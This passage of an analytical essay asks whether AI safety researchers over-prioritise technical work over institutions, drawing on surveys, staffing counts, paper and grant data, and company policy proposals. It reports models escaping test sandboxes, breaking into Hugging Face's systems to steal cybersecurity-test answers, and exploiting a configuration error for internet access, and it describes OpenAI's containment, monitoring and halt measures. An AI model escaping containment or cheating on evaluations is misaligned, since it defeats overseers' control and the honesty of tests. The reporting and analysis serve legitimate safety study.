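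If alignment researchers misjudge one another this much, critics who know them only through their papers may misjudge them more. These errors also weaken some evidence for the defence. Byrnes told Casper that practically every alignment researcher he could think of talks about governance. His impression is limited to the researchers who came to mind, and Berg and colleagues found that even insiders' impressions can be mistaken.

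### AI researchers at large

Surveys of AI researchers in general don't show what safety researchers believe, because the two groups worry about different things. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 people who had written AI papers, most of them at universities or research organisations. Asked for their biggest worry, about 3 per cent named existential risk and 4 per cent named alignment or control, compared with 11 per cent for malicious use. Eighty-seven per cent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

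Someone whose biggest worry is fraud may also fear extinction, so the 3 per cent doesn't measure how many take existential risk seriously. The answers also date from the summer of 2024, and only 7.6 per cent of the people invited took part. Still, the median attendee at the summit saw a one-in-four chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, and that difference is too large for these problems to explain. So a critic who finds that most machine-learning researchers ignore governance has learned very little about the safety researchers the charge is aimed at.

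### Pacing the Frontier

Amodei and Sutskever signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), along with more than a thousand other employees of frontier AI companies. It appeared on 28 July 2026, soon after two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the open internet. They were trying to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

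In a few sentences, the statement's signatories write that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They think society might have to delay that acceleration while it deals with new risks, improves security and sets up closer oversight. But they say every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the world has no tools to "deliberately pace" progress across the industry. They ask only that the US government back an international effort to develop such tools.

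The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on launch day, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The largest groups came from Anthropic (533), OpenAI (330), Google (191) and Meta (62). Mowshowitz (2026) reported 1,224 signatories by the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August in *Open letters about AI development*.

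Many of the signatories are prominent in technical safety. They include Jan Leike and Chris Olah of Anthropic, OpenAI's head of safety Saachi Jain, and Anca Dragan, who oversees AI safety and alignment at Google. Victoria Krakovna, Krueger's co-author on the sociotechnical research agenda, also signed. The total also includes people who are not safety researchers, such as a recruiter, a network engineer and an account executive.

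The statement isn't a poll of the companies either. Mowshowitz reprints an estimate by Andrew Trask, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The other employees may have disagreed, been too busy or never seen it. Signing probably took little courage at the two companies with the most signatories, since both endorsed the statement. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the statement's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

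The signatories did not ask any company to slow down now, though some coverage obscured this, including ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", but that isn't true of all of them. In the comments that akrolsmir copied, David Clyde of OpenAI wrote that he was afraid of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good if done carelessly, and signed so that any attempt would at least be well planned.

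The statement doesn't mention extinction or specify what would trigger a slowdown, who would order one, or what would end it. Nate Soares of MIRI accused the signatories of "softpedaling" and objected that human security measures would be futile against a self-improving superintelligence. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is soft but thinks this was right, because it let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the risks.

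Vague wording attracts more signatures but makes each one less informative. We can safely attribute little more to every signatory than the belief that competition stops companies from slowing down alone, that this may become dangerous, and that governments should help to prepare for it. That is enough to counter the denial claim, because nobody can sincerely sign such a statement while believing that AI risk has no political side. The signatures are much weaker evidence against the sufficiency claim, because a person who thought alignment was the whole problem would also want the option of more time to solve it.

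### Time for what

One signatory, Zachary Kenton, who leads a team at Google working on the oversight of AI systems, comments that he wants the time for technical research on safety and alignment. Another, his colleague Xerxes Dotiwalla, points out that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but not whether it will *keep* behaving well when it matters, and writes that "until that changes" the world needs the option of a slowdown. His argument for the option would apparently no longer hold once researchers had such a test. Both comments fit the sequencing claim, although neither man says that institutions would have nothing left to do.

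Other signatories want institutions for their own sake:

- William Li of OpenAI thinks history shows that creating a technology is not enough to make it benefit people, and wants democratic engagement to steer AI.
- Francesca Surraco of Anthropic asks for binding regulation now, and includes labour markets and democratic institutions among the things at risk.
- Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warns that many proposals for a pause would themselves concentrate power in a few hands.

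Li's and Surraco's reasons would still apply if alignment were completely solved, and so would Drago's worry about who holds the power. But only 70 people, about 6 per cent of the signatories, had left comments by the end of launch day, and people who comment probably have stronger views than people who don't. The comments show that both attitudes to institutions exist inside the companies, but not which is more common.

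All of these samples are self-selected, and none includes many people who think the field's worries are foolish. That would be a serious problem for estimating the exact share of alignment researchers who support a pause. It matters less for the denial claim, which would be true only if a large group of alignment researchers thought politics was irrelevant and had stayed out of the surveys, the interviews and the statement. The evidence against the sufficiency claim is weaker, because only the summit's organisers asked directly about a danger that aligned AI could create, and they asked leaders.

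Someone who signed *Pacing the Frontier* may have gone back to interpretability research the next day. That could be a sensible use of their skills or the misplaced effort that Casper complains of, and the signature doesn't show which. Surveys are also badly suited to testing Elmore's suspicion about why people prefer technical work. People with an unconscious wish for a technical solution won't report it, but it may affect which jobs they take and which projects they fund.

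## Where the field's people, papers and money go

If people in the field prefer technical projects for reasons they don't admit, the preference may still show in how they spend their time and money. A fair test has to count everyone who works on AI risk, including lawyers and campaigners, to avoid the circularity that Byrnes objected to.

### People

McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, tried to count both kinds of worker. He had estimated that in 2022 about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 100 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. His corrected figures for 2025 are 604 and 500, so the technical share apparently fell from 75 per cent to 55 per cent in three years. (An earlier version, which listed one organisation twice, had 620 and 489, or 56 per cent.)

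McAleese listed all the organisations he could find and looked at their team pages, their staff on LinkedIn and what they had published. He then made what he calls an intuitive guess at how many people at each worked full-time on AI safety. His count misses people who work on safety part of the time, and he acknowledges there may be many of them at the big AI companies.

Most of the fall from 75 per cent may come from a change in the list, since McAleese based his 2022 estimate on an older, shorter one. The new list gives each organisation's founding year, and his graphs assume that each has always been its present size. On that assumption, the listed organisations that existed in 2022 had 386 technical workers and 294 others, so the technical share was already 57 per cent.

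The assumption is crude, and it hides a real shift if governance organisations have grown faster than technical ones since 2022. McAleese's one piece of evidence for such growth is that the number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 to over 300. But people can add a fashionable label to a profile without changing what they do.

The present share also depends on who is counted. The non-technical list includes 15 people each at the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which study AI's effects on society and don't come from the tradition concerned with extinction. It also includes 50 at the European AI Office, which the European Union set up to help enforce its AI law. Many of these 80 people might not say they work on AI safety, and the European Union's decision to staff that office shows little about what safety researchers think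 is important.

Other choices push the share the opposite way. McAleese counts METR, Apollo Research and part of the UK's AI Security Institute as technical, with 100 people between them. Testing AI models is technical work, but they do it in large part to inform governments and the public, so a defender of the field could reasonably count them as institutional.

McAleese counts only 40 technical safety workers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One commenter thought Google DeepMind alone had more than 40. Another noticed that McAleese had revised his figures for past years upwards, and inferred that he might still be missing enough technical researchers to raise the total by 50 to 100 per cent. McAleese replied that part of the revision came from a change in his model.

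The technical share varies a great deal with these choices:

| Who counts | Technical | Non-technical | Technical share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The organisations on McAleese's list | 604 | 489 | 55% |
| The same, without AI Now, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the European AI Office | 604 | 409 | 60% |
| The same as the first row, with the three testing organisations moved across | 504 | 589 | 46% |
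| The same as the first row, with twice as many technical workers | 1,208 | 489 | 71% |

(The list has slightly fewer non-technical workers than McAleese's total of 500.) Critics would be wrong on every row to say that almost nobody in the field works on institutions. They would probably be right that most workers are technical, though that depends on how one classifies the people who test models.

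### Papers from companies and universities

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, drawn from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They classified 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability, with the help of a language model that read titles and abstracts.

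Strauss and colleagues found that AI companies increasingly concentrate their research on alignment and testing before release, while academics study bias much more than companies do. They also searched all the papers for keywords about high-stakes uses and risks, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. About 4 per cent of company papers matched, compared with 6 per cent of academic ones.

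Those percentages are shares of all the papers on generative AI, including the many that only try to make models more capable, so they don't show what the companies' safety researchers choose to study. The keywords are also rough. A paper on teenagers who fall in love with chatbots would probably not match unless its title or abstract included a word like "addictive" or "persuasive", while one on reward hacking would, even though that is one of the five problems on the original technical agenda.

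Still, the figures suggest that neither group pays much attention to these areas. Commercial motives can't fully explain why universities, which don't sell chatbots, do only slightly better than the companies. Strauss and colleagues partly blame a preoccupation with existential risk, which they think spread from the companies to academia. They also point out that only the companies have full records of how people use their systems, so an academic who wants to know how often a chatbot misleads doctors may have no way to find out.

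The companies do relatively well on one topic, accuracy, which includes hallucinations and coding errors. They wrote 24 papers on it and the universities wrote 28, although the universities published more than twice as many overall. Without accuracy, the shares fall to about 3 per cent for companies and 5 per cent for universities. On misinformation, the companies wrote eight papers and the universities 53. This pattern fits Critch's expectation that companies will mainly fix the faults that hurt their competitive position, since customers notice when code doesn't run.

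None of this measures work on institutions. Someone who studies how a chatbot behaves in a hospital is still examining an AI system, so more such research would make the field's technical work more useful without making the field less technical. The study therefore supports Casper's later complaint, about *which* technical work people do, better than it supports the charge that they do too much of it. Strauss and colleagues propose an institutional remedy. They want companies to give outside researchers access to data on deployed systems, with legal protection for those who share or study the data.

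### Separation from AI ethics

Critics sometimes cite another study of papers, Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap!*, as evidence that safety researchers ignore society. It examines how often researchers in AI safety write papers with researchers in AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as discrimination and the loss of privacy. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and labelled each author by the keywords in their papers. Among the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of the selected papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same field.

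The method itself produces part of this separation. Co-authors share the keywords of any paper they wrote together, so they are likely to get the same label. Someone whose papers contain only safety keywords can't have a co-author whose papers contain only ethics keywords, because the keywords of their joint paper would count for both of them. Just over half of the 4,564 authors had used both kinds of keyword, so the two groups are far from completely separate.

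Another of the study's measures suggests a smaller gap. Two researchers are one step apart if they have written a paper together, two steps apart if they share a co-author, and so on. Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9 per cent of pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were within five steps of each other. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was 21.5 per cent.

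Safety researchers could have no links to ethics researchers and still work on institutions. An alignment researcher could spend a year working with diplomats on how to inspect data centres under a treaty. This would add no link to AI ethics, and if she published the work as a government report, it wouldn't be in the data at all. Another could write a paper with a fairness researcher on a better way to measure bias in a model, which would link the two fields without involving a court, a regulator or a voter. AI ethics has its own technical side, and when Selbst and colleagues first accused researchers of falling into the solutionism trap, they were writing about fairness researchers.

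Many people in AI ethics know how employers, police forces and courts use software. If the separation between the fields keeps safety researchers from working with them, those researchers will find this harder to learn.

The remedies that safety papers propose are a better guide to whether they neglect institutions. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines the remedies in 1,780 safety papers and 1,770 ethics papers, using their titles and abstracts. The most common kind of remedy in the safety papers was making models robust, for example against attacks and unfamiliar data. Monitoring and interpretability were also prominent. In the ethics papers, fairness and inclusive design came first, but governance, accountability and legal compliance were also common.

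Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sort the ethics papers' remedies into nine broad types, one of which is law and governance. The safety papers' remedies fall into eight types, with no separate one for law and governance, although the papers came from several governance organisations, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, as well as from technical laboratories. The closest equivalent is the engineering of safe deployment, which includes some governance frameworks and standards.

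That is better evidence for the priority claim than the lack of co-authors, but it is still a count of papers, and papers are a much better record of technical research than of institutional work. An interpretability researcher publishes several papers in a good year, while someone who spends that year persuading a legislature to pass a bill may publish none.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that safety papers raise concerns about inadequate governance, including a lack of coordination between countries, and that the language of safety papers has become more similar to that of ethics papers. This may mean that the two fields are converging on the same problems, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that it may partly reflect the spread of AI writing tools, which make prose more alike.

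### Grants

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an online digest. That is more than two-thirds of the total for the funders in the digest, though the estimate leaves out Coefficient Giving's unpublished grants.

Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants grew from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). In a later post, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of that work gives totals for "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. If both sources count grants in the same way, technical safety grants made up 27 per cent of this total in 2024 and 45 per cent in 2025.

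Neither document gives a total for governance. The remaining 55 per cent also includes security and field-building, such as training programmes, so it can't all be governance. Some governance spending may also fall outside the $351 million. The figures therefore show that Coefficient Giving's technical grants grew faster than the rest of the total, but not how it divides its money between technical and governance work.

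The largest grants it describes in 2026 also lean towards technical work:

- $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research and its largest AI safety grant ever.
- More than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory.
- $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks and forecasts AI progress. McAleese counts most of its staff as non-technical.

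This seems surprising given the survey in which leaders of the field ranked advocacy and governance above technical research as priorities for new resources. There are a few ways to explain this without concluding that Coefficient Giving thinks governance is less important.

Technical research costs more per person than policy research because it needs computing power and its employers compete with AI companies for staff. If a technical researcher costs $500,000 a year and a policy researcher $200,000, a funder that pays for equal numbers of each will spend 71 per cent of its money on technical work.

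Large technical grants may also be easier to make. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance says a first grant to a project is typically between $200,000 and $2 million a year. The funder would have to make at least 80 such grants to match in a year what it gave Resolution at once. It describes staff time as the main limit on its impact. The post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that each new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. At $2 million a grant, the new grantmaker would have to find and check at least 15 projects.

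In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, the head of Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team also writes that funders don't receive promising applications for most of the work they would like to see. The gaps include policy work in neglected countries and technology for verifying treaties, but also technical projects such as software to stop people stealing AI models. A shortage of applicants therefore doesn't by itself explain why governance would get less funding.

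Like the field's people, its funding is hard to classify. The first subject in the governance call is "technical AI governance", which includes model testing and cybersecurity. A grant to study how an inspector could check what a data centre is computing would fund technical research for a legal purpose. Coefficient Giving said it expected its governance spending to keep growing in 2026, and some of that growth could go to engineers.

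### What an extra hundred people would do

Even an exact figure for the technical share of the field's effort, say 60 per cent, wouldn't show whether technical work gets too much, because the priority claim is about what an extra hour or dollar would achieve.

Coefficient Giving says in its annual letter that it aims to divide money among its funds by the same standard, which it calls "marginalist". Having that aim does not prove that the present division is right. The chief executive also wants to pay less attention to these trade-offs as budgets grow, because many of the funder's best grants went to organisations it first had to help create.

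An invented example shows how much depends on the standard. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20 per cent, with 12 percentage points coming from misaligned AI and 8 from failures of institutions. Suppose also that the field is about to gain a hundred people, who could all do technical work or all work on institutions.

Suppose misalignment accounts for 12 percentage points of risk and institutional failure for 8. If a hundred more people doing technical work would reduce the risk from misalignment by 5 per cent, they would remove 0.6 points. If the same hundred worked on institutions instead and reduced the risk from institutional failure by 10 per cent, they would remove 0.8 points. All hundred should then work on institutions, even though misalignment is the larger risk and a split in proportion to the risks would put 60 of them in technical work.

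If the effect of institutional work was overestimated by a factor of two, the hundred people would reduce the risk from institutional failure by only 5 per cent, or 0.4 points, and all of them should do technical work instead. The two choices are equally good when institutional work cuts that risk by 7.5 per cent.

The verdict can also change without anyone having made a mistake about how effective the work is:

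| Assumption | Points removed by technical work | Points removed by institutional work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original example | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Institutional work is half as effective | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Only 60 suitable people want the institutional jobs | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Three hundred people have already joined institutional work | 0.60 | 0.58 |

The third row applies to a funder who wants to support more policy work but can't find enough people to do it. The figure in that row is based on the assumption that 60 people achieve 60 per cent as much as a hundred. In the last row, each group of a hundred removes a tenth of the remaining institutional risk, so the first group removes 0.8 points, the second 0.72 and the third 0.65. The fourth group would do slightly more good in technical work. A critic could therefore be right that the field neglects institutions, but only until the field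 had hired 300 people to work on them.

The example leaves out how each kind of work can make the other more valuable, as in Byrnes's formula. It also assumes that technical work does no harm, which Casper would dispute for some alignment research.

Nobody can currently measure either effect to within a factor of two, and an error of that size is enough to reverse the conclusion in the example. Critics and defenders therefore both have to rely on estimates. Headcounts can't replace those estimates, but they can inform them, because the first few people in a neglected area often achieve more than a few extra people in a crowded one.

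A funder could test its priorities by asking independent reviewers, a few years after a round of grants, to compare the weakest technical projects it funded with the best institutional projects it turned down. If the rejected projects still looked better, the funder had probably given technical work too much money, whatever share of the budget that was.

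## Which groups the charge fits

Figures for the whole field can't show which of its members deserve the charge. A company's safety team, a theorist working alone and a foundation that funds policy research face different choices, so a division of effort that is sensible for one could be a mistake for another.

### Laboratory safety teams

A critic who accuses Anthropic or OpenAI of technical solutionism could mean that its researchers believe alignment is enough, that their managers give them only technical work, or that the company has built its strategy around a technical solution. These accusations need separate evidence because one can be true without the others. For example, an engineer at a car maker might vote for lower speed limits, spend her days testing brakes, and work for a firm that lobbies against speed limits.

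Hundreds of employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which is evidence about what they believe. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, is evidence about what safety teams do. Its headings cover containing models during research, testing their alignment, monitoring them, protecting against misuse and disclosing incidents, but none concerns law or government.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) describes the measures in more detail. OpenAI trains research models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to break out of their isolated environments. Monitors track everything its most capable research models do, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Each model must pass a safety review before employees can use it, and another before the public can. From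 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models because one had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access.

A description of how a company handles its own models would probably leave out Congress, so the missing heading is poor evidence that OpenAI's staff think technical work is enough. Some of the measures are also institutional. For example, a rule that keeps a model from staff until reviewers approve it changes what people do, not the model. But OpenAI made this rule and can drop it. If employees disagree about disclosing an incident, the company's own Safety Advisory Group decides. On the day the document came out, California's attorney general said that the state had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents escaped from testing environments, and that it wanted a court to order safeguards. OpenAI couldn't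 relax a court order to catch up with a rival, as it could its own rules.

Google DeepMind's safety researchers explicitly limit their scope. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) sort the severe risks of artificial general intelligence into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, then focus on technical ways to address misuse and misalignment. Structural risks resemble Casper's systemic effects in that nobody could have prevented them just by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment.

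Researchers who define structural risks as harms that aligning each system wouldn't prevent can't also think that aligning each system would make AI safe. They may still give technical work too much priority. Somebody has to deal with structural risks, and a paper about technical work can't show whether Google employs enough people to do it.

### What the companies ask of governments

Company strategy is easier to judge from what executives want governments to do. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued that AI systems might become able to build their own successors. They want the world to have the option of slowing down or pausing so that "societal structures and alignment research" can keep up, which means institutions would adapt alongside alignment research instead of after it. They expect Anthropic would pause if the other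 leading developers verifiably did the same. That would take an agreement among several companies in several countries, and compliance would be hard to verify because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Favaro and Clark also write that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. They don't answer those questions, and MIRI's demand for a halt leaves much the same ones open.

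Dario Amodei went further the same month. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argues that the transparency laws Anthropic supported in 2025 are no longer enough, and takes as his model the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft in the United States. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model's release. Amodei also proposes:

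- wage insurance for people who have to take a lower-paid job
- long-term income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, perhaps with money from taxes on the companies that benefit
- a ban on using fully autonomous weapons inside the United States
- a right for anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government to use AI as capable as the government's own.

The ban on weapons is the strongest evidence against the sufficiency claim. A drone army that carries out an unlawful order is doing what its operator intends, so better alignment with the operator would only make it more dangerous. Amodei points out that human soldiers are more likely to refuse such an order. He wants courts and legislatures to oversee these weapons, either through an off switch controlled by a judge or legal panel or by having developers train the systems to seek out legitimate oversight.

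Amodei's plan has gaps that a critic could fairly call technical. The agency could block a release only over the four dangers, not because the model would help a company dominate the economy or a president evade the courts. Amodei would deal with abuses of power through separate laws, which legislators would still have to pass. The right to AI advice covers only disputes with the government, so a tenant could still face a landlord with much better AI lawyers.

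The sequencing claim fits Amodei better in September 2026, when he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the improvement of AI so that "risk prevention has time to keep up" (Amodei, 2026). He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are good subjects and that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Under this plan, institutions would give engineers more time, although he adds that society must have a say in how people use AI and that public debate needs time too.

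By the end of November, Amodei was asking for a law as well as time. The law proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way of pacing the most capable models. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) says the government could block a training run as well as a release. A body with that power decides whether a company may build a system at all, so the proposal is hard to describe as leaving institutions until later. The comparison with aviation also suggests a permanent regulator, because inspections continued after engineers had learned to build safe aircraft.

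Amodei was the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 agenda that doesn't mention regulators or voters. Ten years later, he wants a regulator that could stop his own company's training runs. He has also relied on a "race to the top", in which good practices at Anthropic push rivals to copy them. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This approach resembles the hope that safety will sell itself, and it should work best for practices that recruits can see from outside. His request for a law suggests he no longer expects the race to the top to be enough.

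He still opposes a pause. He thinks stopping is infeasible, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. So he has considered whether anyone should build the technology, the question Selbst and colleagues warn against skipping, and answered yes. But until a law like the one he proposes exists, Anthropic decides for itself whether AI is safe enough to keep building, and Snoswell's objection that technologists hold too much of the power fully applies.

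OpenAI's policy is harder to classify. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to test models before release, help for people who defend computer systems, and government measures to pace development. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that companies limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

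The sequencing claim fits this proposal better than Amodei's, because technical progress would raise the limits and no outside body would keep them fixed. Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but as Parekh notes, they give government no role.

### Whether the proposals serve the companies

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, read the November proposals as an admission that the companies don't trust themselves. Others suspect a commercial motive. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that the companies may want rules that protect their market position and keep out new competitors. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* points out that Anthropic's June essay came days after the company confidentially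 filed to sell shares to the public. In SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026), Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, says that a freeze would certainly help Anthropic keep its lead in sales to businesses.

AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, calls Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Dave Karpf shares some of this suspicion in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his September proposals "all benefit Anthropic", which already does much of the testing that it wants the law to require of others. Karpf wants the opposite remedy, in which government regulates the companies without letting them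 design the rules. He also repeats Lina Khan's suggestion that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce existing law more aggressively.

Whether a rule helps the leading company depends on whom it covers. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival and both have to wait 75 days, Anthropic stays three months ahead. If the law doesn't cover the rival, perhaps because the rival is abroad, a single wait uses up most of that lead. Mueller's suspicion is therefore reasonable for a rule that covers everyone. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China, which would protect the lead against some rivals that an American law can't reach. That would serve both Anthropic's interests and his stated aim of keeping authoritarian states behind.

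Other parts of the November plan are harder to explain as favours to Anthropic. According to Parekh, companies that complied would still be liable for harm their products caused, and states would be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. And a computing-power threshold, like the one Amodei proposed in June, would not burden a small newcomer until it began training very large models.

*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports a simpler objection from Sacks, who asks why companies need the government's permission to slow down. They can slow down to some extent without it. OpenAI paused for 11 days in the autumn, and Parekh reports that Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic has also adopted its own waiting period before a new model helps to improve the next, but it lasts 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest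 wait that Amodei wants the law to require. The company's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. Investors apparently didn't expect the plan to cost Anthropic much, although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

The companies answer that slowing down alone achieves little. Favaro and Clark write that a pause by one company would change who is in front without creating the wider deliberation the world lacks. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI's pause came "at a real competitive cost". Amodei says that some kinds of coordination among companies are legally difficult without government support. His point is the best reply to Sacks, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking competition law even if their purpose is safety, so they may well need permission that a company slowing down by itself would not.

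A rule can be good even if the companies backing it do so out of self-interest. A car maker that already fits airbags will profit from a law that makes its rivals fit them, and the law may still save thousands of lives. But self-interest is a reason to let someone else draft the details. That objection is about who controls regulation, so it could apply to the companies even if they aren't solutionists.

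The priority claim fits the companies best. Strauss and colleagues found that the companies' research concentrated on alignment and testing before release, and Anthropic promised "substantial financial backing" for its June policy proposals without giving a figure in the essay. Outsiders can't tell whether that backing is large compared with what the company spends on technical safety. The claim is weaker against an individual on a safety team, because a company hired her to examine models and she would probably be of little use to a legislature.

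### Independent theorists and MIRI's change of work

MIRI is the most useful case among the independent theorists because it largely gave up the work critics complain about. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute and later specialised in the mathematical foundations of alignment. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a superintelligence should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. He called this "coherent extrapolated volition".

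The sufficiency claim fits that idea better than it fits anything the companies have published recently, except possibly Safe Superintelligence's home page. If engineers could build such a system, it would work out what people really wanted and act on it, and legislatures would have little left to decide. Resolving political disagreements would become part of the system's specification. People who disagree about abortion or property would have to trust that they would agree if they were wiser, or that the machine would handle their disagreement fairly.

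MIRI changed course mostly because of what it thought was achievable. It started several new lines of technical research in 2017, but in *2020 Updates and Strategy* it reported limited progress on them and said its research leaders were looking for more promising paths. In January 2024, Malo Bourgon announced the new direction in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, which put policy and communications ahead of research. MIRI now thought it "extremely unlikely" that alignment research would move fast enough to prevent extinction. It also saw a "glimmer of hope" in politics, because the release of ChatGPT had made policymakers more willing to discuss the danger.

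During 2024 MIRI's team working on the theory of intelligent agents left, and MIRI also built up a technical governance team to study how governments could verify and enforce a halt. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues to general readers for an international ban on building superintelligence.

Byrnes's formula for the chance of survival, *a* + (1 − *a*)*bc*, shows why pessimism about alignment would lead to this change. An extra percentage point on *a* adds 1 − *bc* points, while a point on *b* adds (1 − *a*)*c*, where *c* is the chance that the relevant parties follow the safety practices. With *a* at 10 per cent, the results are:

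| Outlook | *b* | *c* | Value of a point on *a* (nobody builds it) | Value of a point on *b* (safety practices exist) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pessimistic about alignment | 5% | 50% | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| Optimistic about alignment and compliance | 90% | 90% | 0.19 | 0.81 |

Raising *a* by a point helps a pessimist about twice as much as raising *b* by a point, while the optimist gains more than four times as much from raising *b*. MIRI could still be wrong to campaign for a halt if *a* is much harder to raise than *b*, as it evidently believed before 2023.

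The priority claim is false of MIRI today, because MIRI no longer puts most of its effort into technical work. It is harder to say whether the claim was true in 2010. A campaign for an AI treaty would probably have failed then, but MIRI might have made contacts in government that it lacked when politicians began to listen. MIRI's change of mind also only partly supports critics such as Casper. He wants more institutional work largely because he expects careless and malicious people to cause harm with AI that obeys them, whereas MIRI moved into policy because it doesn't expect AI to obey anyone.

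One organisation's decision does not settle whether the charge fits theorists who stayed. The priority claim against them would need evidence that they could achieve more in policy, which seems unlikely for someone as specialised as Byrnes.

The sequencing claim still mostly holds after MIRI's change, because the halt would buy time for alignment research. The 2024 strategy is a little broader, since MIRI calls for a halt until people understand these systems far better and can keep them out of the hands of malicious or careless actors. Meeting the second condition would take guards, laws and inspectors as well as engineers. It would still allow a single government to own the only superintelligence, if that government kept it secure and was neither malicious nor careless. MIRI doesn't propose any body to judge whether a government meets those requirements.

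The sequencing claim fits MIRI and the commenter who expected smarter AI to solve coordination problems. Other theorists, such as Critch and Grietzer, reject that order, so a critic can't extend the claim to independent theorists in general without finding out what more of them think.

### Effective-altruist governance researchers

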